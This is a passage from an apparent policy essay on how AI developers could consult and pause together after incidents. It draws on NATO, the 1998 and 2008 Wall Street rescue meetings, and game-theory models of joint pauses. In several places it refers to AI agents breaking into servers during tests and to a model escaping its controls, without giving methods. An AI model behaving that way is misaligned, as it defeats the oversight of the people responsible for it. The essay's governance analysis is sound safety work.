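| Moving a surveillance aircraft | the military commander authorised it | the aircraft went to the region |
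| Issuing a formal joint statement | every member's | Britain and others proposed one, but NATO did not adopt it |
| Shooting down missiles over Ukraine | every member's | no consensus |

In a post on the day of the meeting, reproduced in Enikos.gr's *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026), NATO's spokesperson said that Russia bore full responsibility and that all allies stood in solidarity with Poland. The more formal statement, on Russia's sabotage and other hybrid attacks, failed. According to ERR's *Politico*, an Estonian summary of Politico's reporting, members bordering Russia pressed for a strong response, while others feared escalation and the United States wanted to keep Russia in peace talks. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reported that Secretary General Mark Rutte said there was "no consensus" on shooting down missiles. He later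 said the same of a narrower plan for Poland to act alone.

Developers should also set a separate threshold for each step, because some mistakes do more harm than others. A needless meeting wastes an hour or two, but a needless public statement can damage a company's reputation, and a needless pause can delay its work by months. One developer's request could therefore be enough to call a meeting. A joint statement could need a majority, provided that it names the companies that support it. A joint pause would need the consent of each company that is to pause, since no one can compel a company to take part, and even those that consent might not keep to it.

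NATO's commander could move the aircraft without waiting for the ambassadors to agree on a policy. Developers could similarly authorise a convener in advance to take a few limited steps, such as circulating a technical warning or asking a shared testing company to suspend an exercise. They would have to agree on these steps before an incident, when none of them knows whose model will cause it.

### Five developers and a possible emergency

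A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of a calling threshold. Suppose five developers each look at a worrying event and independently decide whether to ask for a meeting. Each has a 0.6 probability of recognising a real emergency and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm when there is no emergency.

If *n* developers each call with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them call is the sum, from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*, of

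C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* developers from *n*. For example, at least two of the five recognise a real emergency unless none or exactly one does, so the chance is 1 − 0.4^5 − (5 × 0.6 × 0.4^4), or about 0.91. The last column of the table shows what happens if the originating developer never calls and only the other four might.

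| Calls needed | Real emergencies that lead to a meeting | Non-emergencies that lead to a meeting | Real emergencies, if the originating developer never calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 41% | 97% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% | 82% |
| 3 | 68% | 1% | 48% |
| 4 | 34% | under 0.1% | 13% |
| 5 | 8% | almost none | 0% |

Unanimity is a bad rule for calling a meeting, because the developers would fail to meet in more than nine emergencies out of ten. Whether to require one developer's call or two is a closer choice, and depends on how common real emergencies are. If the developers see 100 worrying events a year and ten are real emergencies, a one-call rule leads to about 47 meetings, 37 of them needless. A two-call rule leads to about 16 meetings, seven of them needless, but misses about three more emergencies every four years.

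On these figures, the one-call rule is better if missing an emergency is worse than holding about 38 needless meetings. Missing one is probably worse if the meetings are short calls between engineers and a missed emergency could mean another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The two-call rule looks better if each meeting takes chief executives' time, or if people stop attending because most calls are pointless.

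### Why real developers would not fit the model

Real developers would not judge independently, because they read the same research and several have used the same outside tester. If all five always reached the same conclusion, every rule in the table would lead to a meeting in 60 percent of emergencies and 10 percent of non-emergencies. Real developers would fall somewhere between this case and the independent one, so the choice of threshold would matter less than the table suggests.

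Developers may also have very unequal evidence. On 5 July OpenAI was presumably the only developer that knew of the server takeover, so a rule requiring two developers to call a meeting would have prevented one unless OpenAI had first confided in a competitor.

Competitors that hear of an incident may call a meeting just to embarrass the originating developer. Suppose this raises each competitor's chance of calling a meeting over a non-emergency from 0.1 to 0.3, while the originating developer never calls one. Under a one-call rule, 76 percent of non-emergencies would lead to a meeting, compared with 35 percent under a two-call rule. Competitors might also vote for a joint statement because it would hurt a rival, or against a joint pause because they hoped to overtake one.

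A company has some reason not to call meetings for effect, since it can expect the same treatment after its own next incident. NATO's record suggests that such restraint can be strong. The allies have made nine formal calls in all, but if each of the 32 members independently had even a 1 percent chance of calling a meeting over a minor event, about 28 percent of minor events would lead to one. However, the allies also consult continuously, so they seldom need a formal call.

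### Recusal, an independent caller and non-objection

Developers could deal with the originating developer's conflict of interest by recusing it from certain decisions. It should still attend, because it has most of the facts. But recusal achieves little if the threshold for calling a meeting stays high. Only 13 percent of real emergencies lead to a meeting if all four remaining developers must agree, compared with 82 percent if two are enough.

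Recusal also depends on everyone knowing whose incident it is. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had break-ins during Irregular's tests, so in a group of those four nobody would have been left to decide. And recusal makes little sense for a joint pause, because the originating developer is usually the one that most needs to take part.

NATO tends to defer to the member concerned. Jauns.lv's *NATO austrumu flanga valstu centieni panākt izlēmīgāku rīcību pret Krieviju*, which also draws on Politico, reports that drone attacks on commercial ships in the Black Sea had killed between five and ten Turkish citizens over the previous year. Turkey nevertheless opposed a larger NATO response because it did not want to militarise the sea, and the alliance had no mandate to expand its presence there. Deference is easier to justify in this case because Turkey was the victim. The equivalent in AI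 would be to give weight to Hugging Face's wishes, not OpenAI's, for instance about which details of Hugging Face's systems competitors may see.

Another option is to let an independent member, with no product to sell, call a meeting alone, while also letting any two developers call one together. If the independent member judges incidents as accurately as any one developer, and independently of them, about 97 percent of emergencies and 17 percent of non-emergencies would lead to a meeting. This rule would catch nearly as many emergencies as letting any developer call a meeting alone, with fewer than half the false alarms. The figures depend on the independent member seeing the evidence, so the companies would have to give that person regular access to incident logs. The independent member might still be reluctant to call a meeting. If the reports about the secretary general's office are right,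 the people who run a consultation system may worry about overusing it.

For statements, developers could replace consent with non-objection. Under what diplomats call a silence procedure, the convener circulates a draft, and it counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. If each of five companies independently had a 0.6 probability of approving a draft, a 0.1 probability of objecting, and otherwise failed to reply in time, all five would approve only 8 percent of drafts, but 59 percent would draw no objection.

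Non-objection works best for a factual warning, where a company's silence usually means only that its legal review is unfinished. The deadline must be long enough for someone in another time zone to see the draft, and any company that objects can still block it. Non-objection is a poor way to agree on a pause, because a silent company may have left an email unanswered without telling its engineers to stop work.

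## The bank meetings of 1998 and 2008: a convener that could not compel

In September 1998, fourteen competing banks and securities firms agreed within two days to put about $3.6 billion into Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose collapse could have hurt them all. GIFCT's members have never had to put up anything valuable together. Ten years later, Wall Street's leading firms met to try to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers, but failed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the arm of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street, called and hosted both meetings but could not order any of the firms to pay.

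### LTCM, September 1998

LTCM held about $30 of debt for every dollar of capital and bet mainly that price gaps between similar securities would narrow, as Fleming and Liu explain in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. When Russia stopped paying its debts in August 1998, the gaps widened, and the fund lost 44 percent of its value in a month.

The New York Fed had no regulatory authority over LTCM. It learned the details because the fund volunteered them, as its president told Congress in *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998). On Friday 18 September, one of the firms helping LTCM look for new investors asked if it could show the Fed what it knew, but LTCM's partners preferred to do this themselves. On Sunday, Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, visited LTCM's offices with a Treasury official and found that the fund's positions were much larger than other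 firms imagined. The officials had to rely on what LTCM told them. They did not examine the fund's books or do their own analysis, according to GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors.

McDonough feared that if LTCM defaulted, its more than 75 trading partners would all sell at once, pushing down prices and hurting even investors who had never dealt with the fund. He said he might have judged the risk differently in calmer markets. Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, went further in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* (1998), testifying that the same trouble might have had little effect 18 months earlier. The decision to call the meeting therefore depended on the state of the markets as well as the size of the loss, which a fixed threshold like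 those in the AI incident laws would not have captured.

Fisher began on Tuesday morning by inviting Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms he thought knew most about LTCM, and they agreed to add the Swiss bank UBS. The four set up three working groups. Two went to LTCM's offices to see whether firms could take over its bonds or its shares, and decided neither was feasible. The third drafted a plan for a joint investment. Thirteen firms met to discuss that plan at about 8.30 p.m., but they disagreed over how much each should pay and would not commit at such short notice.

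On Wednesday, a group led by the investor Warren Buffett made a rival offer of $250 million for the fund and promised to put in another $3.75 billion. McDonough adjourned the meeting so LTCM could consider it. LTCM said it could not get its investors' approval before the offer lapsed at 12.30 p.m., about an hour after it arrived. The firms resumed at 1 p.m. and agreed at about 6 p.m. to buy 90 percent of the fund.

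McDonough testified that Fed officials had no part in settling the terms. But he had told LTCM's partners while Buffett's offer was open that a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush. At the hearing, he called this "as close to the edge as any senior central banker should ever go" (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, *Hedge Fund Operations*, hearing transcript, 1998). The committee's chairman, Jim Leach, thought the Fed had gone too far by putting together a group that competed with a private bidder.

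### Why two refusals did not sink the deal

Bear Stearns and the French bank Crédit Agricole took part in the talks but declined to pay. GAO does not give their reasons. Bear Stearns was a significant creditor, since it was LTCM's main broker and handled much of its trading.

The other firms agreed on mostly equal shares. Eleven paid about $300 million each, Société Générale about $125 million, and Paribas and Lehman Brothers about $100 million each. Using mostly equal shares probably helped them finish in an afternoon, since nobody had to prove which firm stood to lose most.

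LTCM needed a fixed sum, and it did not matter which creditors supplied it. If the two that refused had each paid $300 million, the eleven largest contributors could have paid about $245 million each, so the refusals cost each contributor about $55 million. That was tolerable compared with the several billion dollars that McDonough thought LTCM's trading partners might lose. The contributors also tolerated about sixty smaller creditors who paid nothing.

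There was a limit to how many banks could drop out, though. If one of the eleven had also left, the other ten could have covered its share with $30 million more each. If five had left, the remaining six would have had to pay $550 million each, and some of them would probably have left too. *A Hedge Fund Falters, So the Fed Persuades Big Banks to Ante* (Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) reports that David Komansky, Merrill Lynch's chairman, pleaded with the others to set aside their misgivings, perhaps for this reason.

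The firms had their money back by the end of 1999, but it is less clear that they averted a disaster. In *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management*, Haubrich (2007) quotes Greenspan's guess that the probability of a systemic collapse was "significantly below 50 percent". He also quotes Kevin Dowd of the Cato Institute, who argued that LTCM would have survived without the intervention and that the intervention got its managers a better deal.

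People also disagree about whether the firms needed a convener. Fed officials told GAO that the creditors would probably not have cooperated without the Fed, while Greenspan told Congress that the same group might conceivably have formed on its own. Myron Scholes, one of LTCM's partners, supports the officials, writing that some firms were withholding collateral they owed the fund and others were claiming to be first in line for payment. Each was acting sensibly for itself but making bankruptcy more likely. Scholes had his own reputation to protect, but creditors often behave this way when a borrower is failing. A meeting lets each of them see whether the others will hold off.

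### Lehman Brothers, September 2008

On Friday 12 September 2008, US officials summoned the heads of the big Wall Street firms to the New York Fed. The plan was for the British bank Barclays to buy most of Lehman Brothers, while the other firms financed the assets that Barclays did not want. The plan failed, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy the following Monday.

The firms knew less about Lehman than their predecessors had known about LTCM. Experts from the largest banks could not agree that Friday whether Lehman was solvent, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, a chapter of the official report on the crisis. They thought Lehman had overvalued its property, and if the property was worth half the stated value, the bank's capital was gone. Jamie Dimon, the head of JP Morgan, was later asked whether Lehman had been solvent and said he still could not answer.

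Accounts differ on how near the firms came to a deal.

| Account | The other firms' financing | What stopped the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei Times (2009) | on Saturday, Wall Street was reluctant to pay | British officials wanted a large guarantee, from private firms or the US Treasury |
| CNN Money (2008) | by Sunday morning, a participant said, there was "a doable deal on the table" | the deal needed the approval of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) |
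| FCIC | a consortium failed to agree on a rescue | two last-minute deals fell through, and the US government chose not to step in |
| GlobalCapital's *Lack Of Guarantee Led To Lehman Failure*, citing the New York Fed's general counsel | not covered | no bank would guarantee Lehman's trades |

The first two accounts are compatible, because reluctant bankers may have agreed overnight. The FCIC's is harder to reconcile with CNN Money's, whose source was an unnamed participant with a reason to say that the firms had done their part. But the firms may have agreed to finance the unwanted assets without solving the guarantee problem. Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* calls the guarantee the key point of debate. Someone had to guarantee Lehman's trades when markets opened on Monday, or its trading partners would have abandoned it before Barclays could complete the purchase.

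Barclays could not settle this without British officials. The Bank of England thought British banks were short of capital and Barclays was taking on too much. Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, told Channel 4 News that he had refused to weaken rules protecting shareholders. He denied telling the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, that Britain would not "import your cancer", though he confirmed the general story. On Sunday morning Paulson told Lehman's president, "Deal's off. The FSA has turned it down," according to CNN Money's *A flag on the play*. Paulson blamed the FSA, but its objection would have been much weaker if he had offered a guarantee himself.

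Six months earlier, in March 2008, a Fed loan had kept Bear Stearns out of bankruptcy, as the New York Fed's general counsel testified (Baxter (2010)). The Fed then offered up to $30 billion in financing to help JP Morgan buy Bear Stearns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns*. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later said that the law did not allow a similar loan to Lehman because Lehman lacked the collateral, and that Lehman would have failed even with one. But three days before the meeting, Paulson's chief of staff wrote in an email that he couldn't "stomach us bailing out lehman", and the FCIC lists political and philosophical reasons among the government's motives. The refusal was probably a choice as well as a legal constraint. The March rescue may also have made the firms slower to pay, since it showed them that the government might pay if they waited.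 In 1998 nobody at the meeting had mentioned public money.

### The conditions that differed

| Condition | LTCM, 1998 | Lehman, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure to loss | the firms would lose if LTCM failed, and could afford to pay | the firms would lose if Lehman failed, but were already losing heavily elsewhere |
| Full view of the facts | LTCM opened its positions to the leading firms | experts could not agree whether Lehman was solvent |
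| Remedy within the participants' power | the firms could supply the whole sum | they could finance some assets but not complete the sale |
| Parties outside the room | LTCM's owners accepted, and the rival bidder withdrew | Barclays needed British approval, and possibly a US guarantee |

The two cases differ in four conditions, so nobody can tell which condition mattered most. Lehman was also a much bigger problem than LTCM. Still, each condition is worth checking for among AI developers.

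Exposure to loss is the least promising. According to the Richmond Fed, everyone at the 1998 meeting faced big losses on loans to LTCM or investments in it. But an AI incident can hurt one developer and help its competitors. Developers share the risk if they have the same fault, as Irregular's clients did, or if a scandal would bring strict rules for the whole industry. Exposure can also shrink before anyone meets. In the days before the Lehman meeting, JP Morgan, Citigroup and Bank of America demanded more collateral from Lehman, which protected them and left each with less reason to save it. A developer that has quietly fixed a shared flaw in its own systems is in a similar position.

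LTCM disclosed its positions because it needed the other firms' money. An originating developer needs nothing comparable from its competitors, except perhaps a promise not to race ahead while it repairs the fault. It also may not understand the incident, as OpenAI did not on 5 July 2026. The 1998 firms do offer one useful precedent for handling secrets. Six of them sent representatives to run LTCM and relieved them of their regular duties, and McDonough said that antitrust law required a strict wall between these people and their employers. Developers could lend engineers to an originating developer on the same terms, though few would want to give up their best people for weeks.

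The 2008 case also shows why developers should arrange access to information in advance. That August, officials revived a proposal for a standing "default management group" of senior executives who would plan for a big firm's failure. They moved cautiously because this might "spook the market", and were reluctant to ask for copies of Lehman's trading contracts for the same reason. Lehman failed before they had finished. A request for a developer's incident logs would cause much less alarm if the convener asked every developer for them every month.

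AI developers look better placed to carry out a remedy than the banks of 2008 were, because each can stop its own tests, repair its own software or pause its own training without a foreign regulator's permission. But a single developer that refuses to pause may prolong the danger, whereas the firms that refused to invest in LTCM in 1998 could not undo the rescue the others had paid for. The LTCM investors also recovered their money, while developers that pause do not get the lost time back. The 1998 deal is therefore a better model for joint steps that need only enough contributors, such as paying for an outside investigation or lending staff to contain an escaped agent, than for a pause.

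A meeting of the Frontier Model Forum's members would leave out several developers, the victims and any authorities that might object to a joint step. McDonough telephoned foreign central banks in the early hours of the Wednesday, before the final talks. Paulson had also spoken to Darling in the week before the Lehman meeting, which shows that a call is not always enough. A convener needs to know before the meeting whose consent a plan requires and what those parties would want in return.

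### The Fed's informal leverage

Sceptics can object that the banks paid in 1998 because the Fed was asking. McDonough insisted that no Fed official had pressured anyone, and GAO found no evidence of direct pressure. But GAO thought a call from the Fed might have created indirect pressure, and the firms' ties to the Fed make this plausible. The Fed supervised three of the fourteen firms. All but one of the fourteen were primary dealers, which trade government securities directly with the Fed. At least ten had applications, some for mergers, that needed the Fed's approval then or later.

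These ties also gave the Fed knowledge that the firms valued. Bernanke (2007) recalled in *Drexel Burnham Lambert* that when that securities firm was failing in 1990, the Fed could address banks' worries because it already supervised the main banks and knew the payments system in detail.

An AI convener may have little of the Fed's leverage. The Frontier Model Forum depends on its members and has no licences or mergers to approve. A government could have more leverage, as a customer or a regulator, but companies might tell it less. Leverage also makes a convener less neutral. Leach suspected the Fed of steering the result because of its power, even though the consortium's members called it an "honest broker".

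However, leverage was clearly not sufficient, though it may have been necessary in 1998. Bear Stearns was also a primary dealer, and it refused to contribute that year. In 2008 the New York Fed had at least as much influence and the Treasury secretary was in the building, but Lehman still failed.

Some of what Fisher did required no leverage over the banks. He invited the best-informed firms first, let them divide the work, and brought in the rest only when there was a draft to argue about. An AI convener could do the same on the night of an incident if the companies took its calls, but asking them for something worth $300 million each would be much harder.

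## The coordinated pausing proposal: from notice to joint action

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that frontier developers stop some of their work together whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability in a model. Developers have since taken some of the proposed steps individually, but there is no public sign that rivals have agreed to stop together. The banks that rescued LTCM could make up for the two that refused, but no developer can pause on a rival's behalf. Whether talk alone could get developers to pause together depends mostly on what one of them would gain by carrying on after its rivals had stopped.

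### Five steps and four versions

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises the scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
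3. Other developers receive notice of the failure, pause their own similar models and hold back related research too.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The order of the steps helps make a warning believable. A developer benefits when its rivals stop work, so it has a reason to exaggerate a danger, but the proposal requires it to stop its own work first. This requirement deters exaggeration less in a company that has fallen behind, since it gives up less by pausing than the leaders do.

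The scheme also strengthens the incentive to test. A developer that expects a failed test to halt only its own product has a reason not to look very hard for problems. If its rivals have to pause as well, finding a problem puts it at less of a disadvantage.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which models are "similar". Rivals keep their training methods secret, so each would have to judge its own models and would have a reason to find them different. The scheme also relies on a capability trigger, so it may miss a model that escapes its controls without reaching any preset capability threshold.

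Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what commits a developer to pause.

| Version | What developers commit to | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | nothing, though they would face public pressure | nobody |
| Pausing agreement | a contract with one another to commission outside tests, report failures and pause | the other developers, through the courts |
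| Mutual auditor | separate contracts with one auditor, which tests all their models and tells them when to pause | the auditor, through the courts |
| Pausing requirements | obeying a law or regulation | the state |

Only voluntary pausing relies on consultation alone. The two contractual versions would create enforcement power if the contracts were lawful. Felstead doubts this most for the pausing agreement.

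Developers have tried parts of the scheme. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's models, but only on those already public. In August 2026 OpenAI came close to taking the first two steps alone. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking capability. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level, and it paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

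The legal version has attracted the most public support. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting regulators block a model's training as well as its release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies seem to contain no equivalent of the two contractual versions.

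### When talk can produce a joint pause

Suppose developers A and B have both heard about a failed test, and each must decide whether to pause. The invented numbers in the table show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to pause, it does better by pausing (4) than by continuing (3). If A expects B to continue, it does better by continuing (2) than by pausing alone (0). The same is true for B. Both pausing and both continuing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither company could gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone.

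Both companies prefer the joint pause, but they may still fail to reach it. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from continuing. Pausing is better for A only if *p* is above 2/3. So if each company thinks the other is only 50 percent likely to pause, both will continue. Talking can help, because a believable promise to pause raises *p*.

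Now change the payoffs so that continuing alone is the best outcome.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by continuing than by pausing. The only stable outcome is for both to continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A promise may change what A believes about B, but it doesn't change A's best choice. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reach the same conclusion about messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. They argue that such talk can matter but doesn't reliably lead to the best outcome.

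It is hard to know whether developers face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Pausing alone is the worst outcome in both games, so Axios's reason for calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma, that any company that slows down alone risks defeat, fits either one. The games differ in whether a developer would rather stop or carry on once its rivals have stopped. A shared fault is a reason to stop, and a chance to win rivals' customers is a reason to carry on, so which game applies probably depends on the incident and the length of the pause. A two-week pause to repair a shared test environment looks like a stag hunt, but a six-month pause in training could easily become a prisoner's dilemma.

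A company that pauses alone may also lose less than either table assumes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) from November to January. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If pausing alone were worth more than 2 in the stag hunt, each company would pause whatever the other did, and they would not need to talk.

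The share price is weak evidence of this because it was already moving a great deal. Anthropic had been publicly traded for eleven days, and its value had fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion in that time, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei himself called the delays costly and said that six weeks was substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

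### Whether to believe a promise to pause

Even in the stag hunt, B has a reason to doubt A's promise to pause. Farrell and Rabin suggest testing a statement of intent by asking whether the speaker would want to keep its word if the listener believed it, and whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. A's promise passes the first test, because once B pauses, A gets 4 from pausing and 3 from continuing. It fails the second, because if A secretly means to continue, it gets 3 if B pauses and only 2 if B doesn't, so A would still want B to believe the promise.

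The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that an honest company and a dishonest one would therefore both make such a promise, so the listener learns nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talk would still do a lot to help the players coordinate. Farrell had earlier replied that Aumann's argument is compelling if A decides what to do before speaking. But if A speaks before deciding, it may reason that B now believes it, in which case pausing is also A's best choice.

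Two experiments tested this with students playing for small sums. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players announce their intentions. They compared a stag hunt in which a deceiver gains from the other player's trust with one in which the deceiver gains nothing from it. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, let only one player send a message and added a prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

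| Game | Promises to cooperate that senders kept | Joint cooperation without talk | Joint cooperation with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, deceiver gains nothing | 87% | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, deceiver gains | 45% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, deceiver gains | 94% | 13–21% | 86% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | about 10% | not tested | 2% |

The prisoner's dilemma result is as bad as the theory predicts. The two stag hunts in which a deceiver gains gave conflicting results, with Clark and colleagues' supporting Aumann's argument and Charness's going against it. One possible reason is that a deceiver gained more in Clark and colleagues' game: 200 points, where joint cooperation was worth 1,000, compared with 10 points out of 90 in Charness's. Another is that only one side sent messages in Charness's game. In the developers' stag hunt above, a deceiver gains 1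 where a joint pause is worth 4, which is proportionally more than in either experiment. Developers also have reputations to protect, which may discourage deception, and far more money at stake, which may encourage it.

Communication can also do harm. In a game run by Clark and colleagues, where players could gain by deceiving each other, one player cooperated while the other did not in 27 percent of pairs without communication and 47 percent with it. For developers, this would mean more companies pausing alone because they believed a rival that said it would pause too.

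Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders choose their action before writing their message. Cooperation was then much closer to its level without messages. This is a reason for developers to talk soon after an incident, before each company's managers settle on a plan and the meeting becomes an exchange of prepared statements.

Warnings about danger raise a similar problem. Farrell and Rabin describe a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a listener can't trust a precise figure from a speaker who wants to exaggerate slightly. The listener may be able to trust a vague category, because moving up a whole category would exaggerate more than the speaker wants. A developer's claim that its model is "7.4 out of 10" dangerous might therefore be less credible than a warning limited to either "check your systems" or "stop this kind of training".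 If the developer would gain a lot by halting its rivals, neither kind of warning would be credible.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies already contain promises that depend on what rivals do. By contrast, Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment that did not mention rivals. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

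Anthropic's full argument is in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will pause first.

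Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. An advocate of the change inside the company replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression. If so, the old promise was conditional too, though few rivals would have known how much to rely on it.

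The new policy sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct affects what Anthropic will do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and no competitor will soon have one | delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
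| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means, roughly, that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress. The promises to delay would therefore not apply to an incident like the Hugging Face breach unless the model involved had reached that level. They also do not cover the case in which several developers are about equally advanced and some have weak safeguards, which is when a joint pause would be most useful. Anthropic says it would strongly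 consider pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so in any circumstances. This freedom is valuable, but rivals cannot rely on it because it is not a commitment to pause.

OpenAI's provision works in the other direction, because a rival's conduct can loosen its requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Rivals would at least learn of the change, and outsiders could easily see the release that prompted it. The provision may not last, because OpenAI said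 in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Consultation could make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies, and rivals could supply some of that information. But no developer will act first if each waits for strong evidence that the others are acting.

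A convener could solve part of this by collecting the conditions in private. Farrell and Rabin point out that informal talk usually lacks a mediator, who could reveal one side's information only if the other side's information made that useful. Suppose five developers each tell a convener how many others must pause before they will. A and B each require two others, C and D each require three, and E refuses in all cases, so none of them would pause first. The convener can announce that A, B, C and D will pause together, since each would then be joined by three others, which meets all four conditions.

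The result is fragile. If D required four others, it would drop out because E refuses. That would leave C with only two others, so C would drop out too, followed by A and B. A developer that meant to continue could also give a false condition, just as A could make a false promise in the stag hunt. Private conditions protect honest companies from pausing too early but do not show whether anyone has stopped.

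### How others could tell that a developer has paused

Customers can see whether a company has released a product, but training takes place inside the company, and a rival may not learn of it for months. Even a public announcement can leave it unclear what has stopped. After Anthropic's announcement in November, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to a model's release, whereas Mathur described a delay to pre-training. Scripps News reported both, and said Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months. A promise to pause therefore has to name the activity, the models it covers and the conditions for restarting.

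Independent evaluators working inside each company could check whether it had stopped the training named in the pause. Amodei has proposed laws that would give such evaluators employee-like access to developers' internal operations, and developers could give this access voluntarily as part of a pause. An evaluator might look at which jobs were running on the company's computers and tell the convener only whether the named training had stopped, which would reveal few secrets. But the evaluator would need to know about every computer the company used, including rented ones. Anthropic is moving its most sensitive training to highly restricted clusters. This leaves fewer places to inspect, but the company would still have to let evaluators in.

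Evaluators must also be free to report bad news quickly. Anthropic lets reviewers of its risk reports publish their concerns, as long as they protect confidential information, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The same freedom to publish would suit a pause, but 30 days would be too long to wait, because a company could do a lot of training in that time.

Published milestones take fewer resources. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals with target dates and grades its own progress. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as effectively as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company recorded it as complete on 6 October, almost three months early (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

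A list like this could help with the last step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme if developers published what they had to achieve before restarting. Rivals could then see whether a company had changed its conditions during the pause. They would still need someone to inspect the company to know whether it had met those conditions or had kept training in the meantime. Amodei said he might extend Anthropic's delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, but he still judges that progress himself.

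Developers could also pause in short stages, each continuing only if the others did. This can work even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that cheats in one stage loses the benefit of later ones. Farrell and Rabin describe the same logic in a price-raising cartel, where each firm restricts its output until another cheats. This resemblance is one reason competition lawyers would be interested.

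Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats every week, and after each week there is a probability *d* that the danger persists and the pause is still needed. A developer that keeps its promise gets 3 a week. One that cheats gets 4 a week for the *L* weeks before the others find out and resume, and 1 a week after that. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

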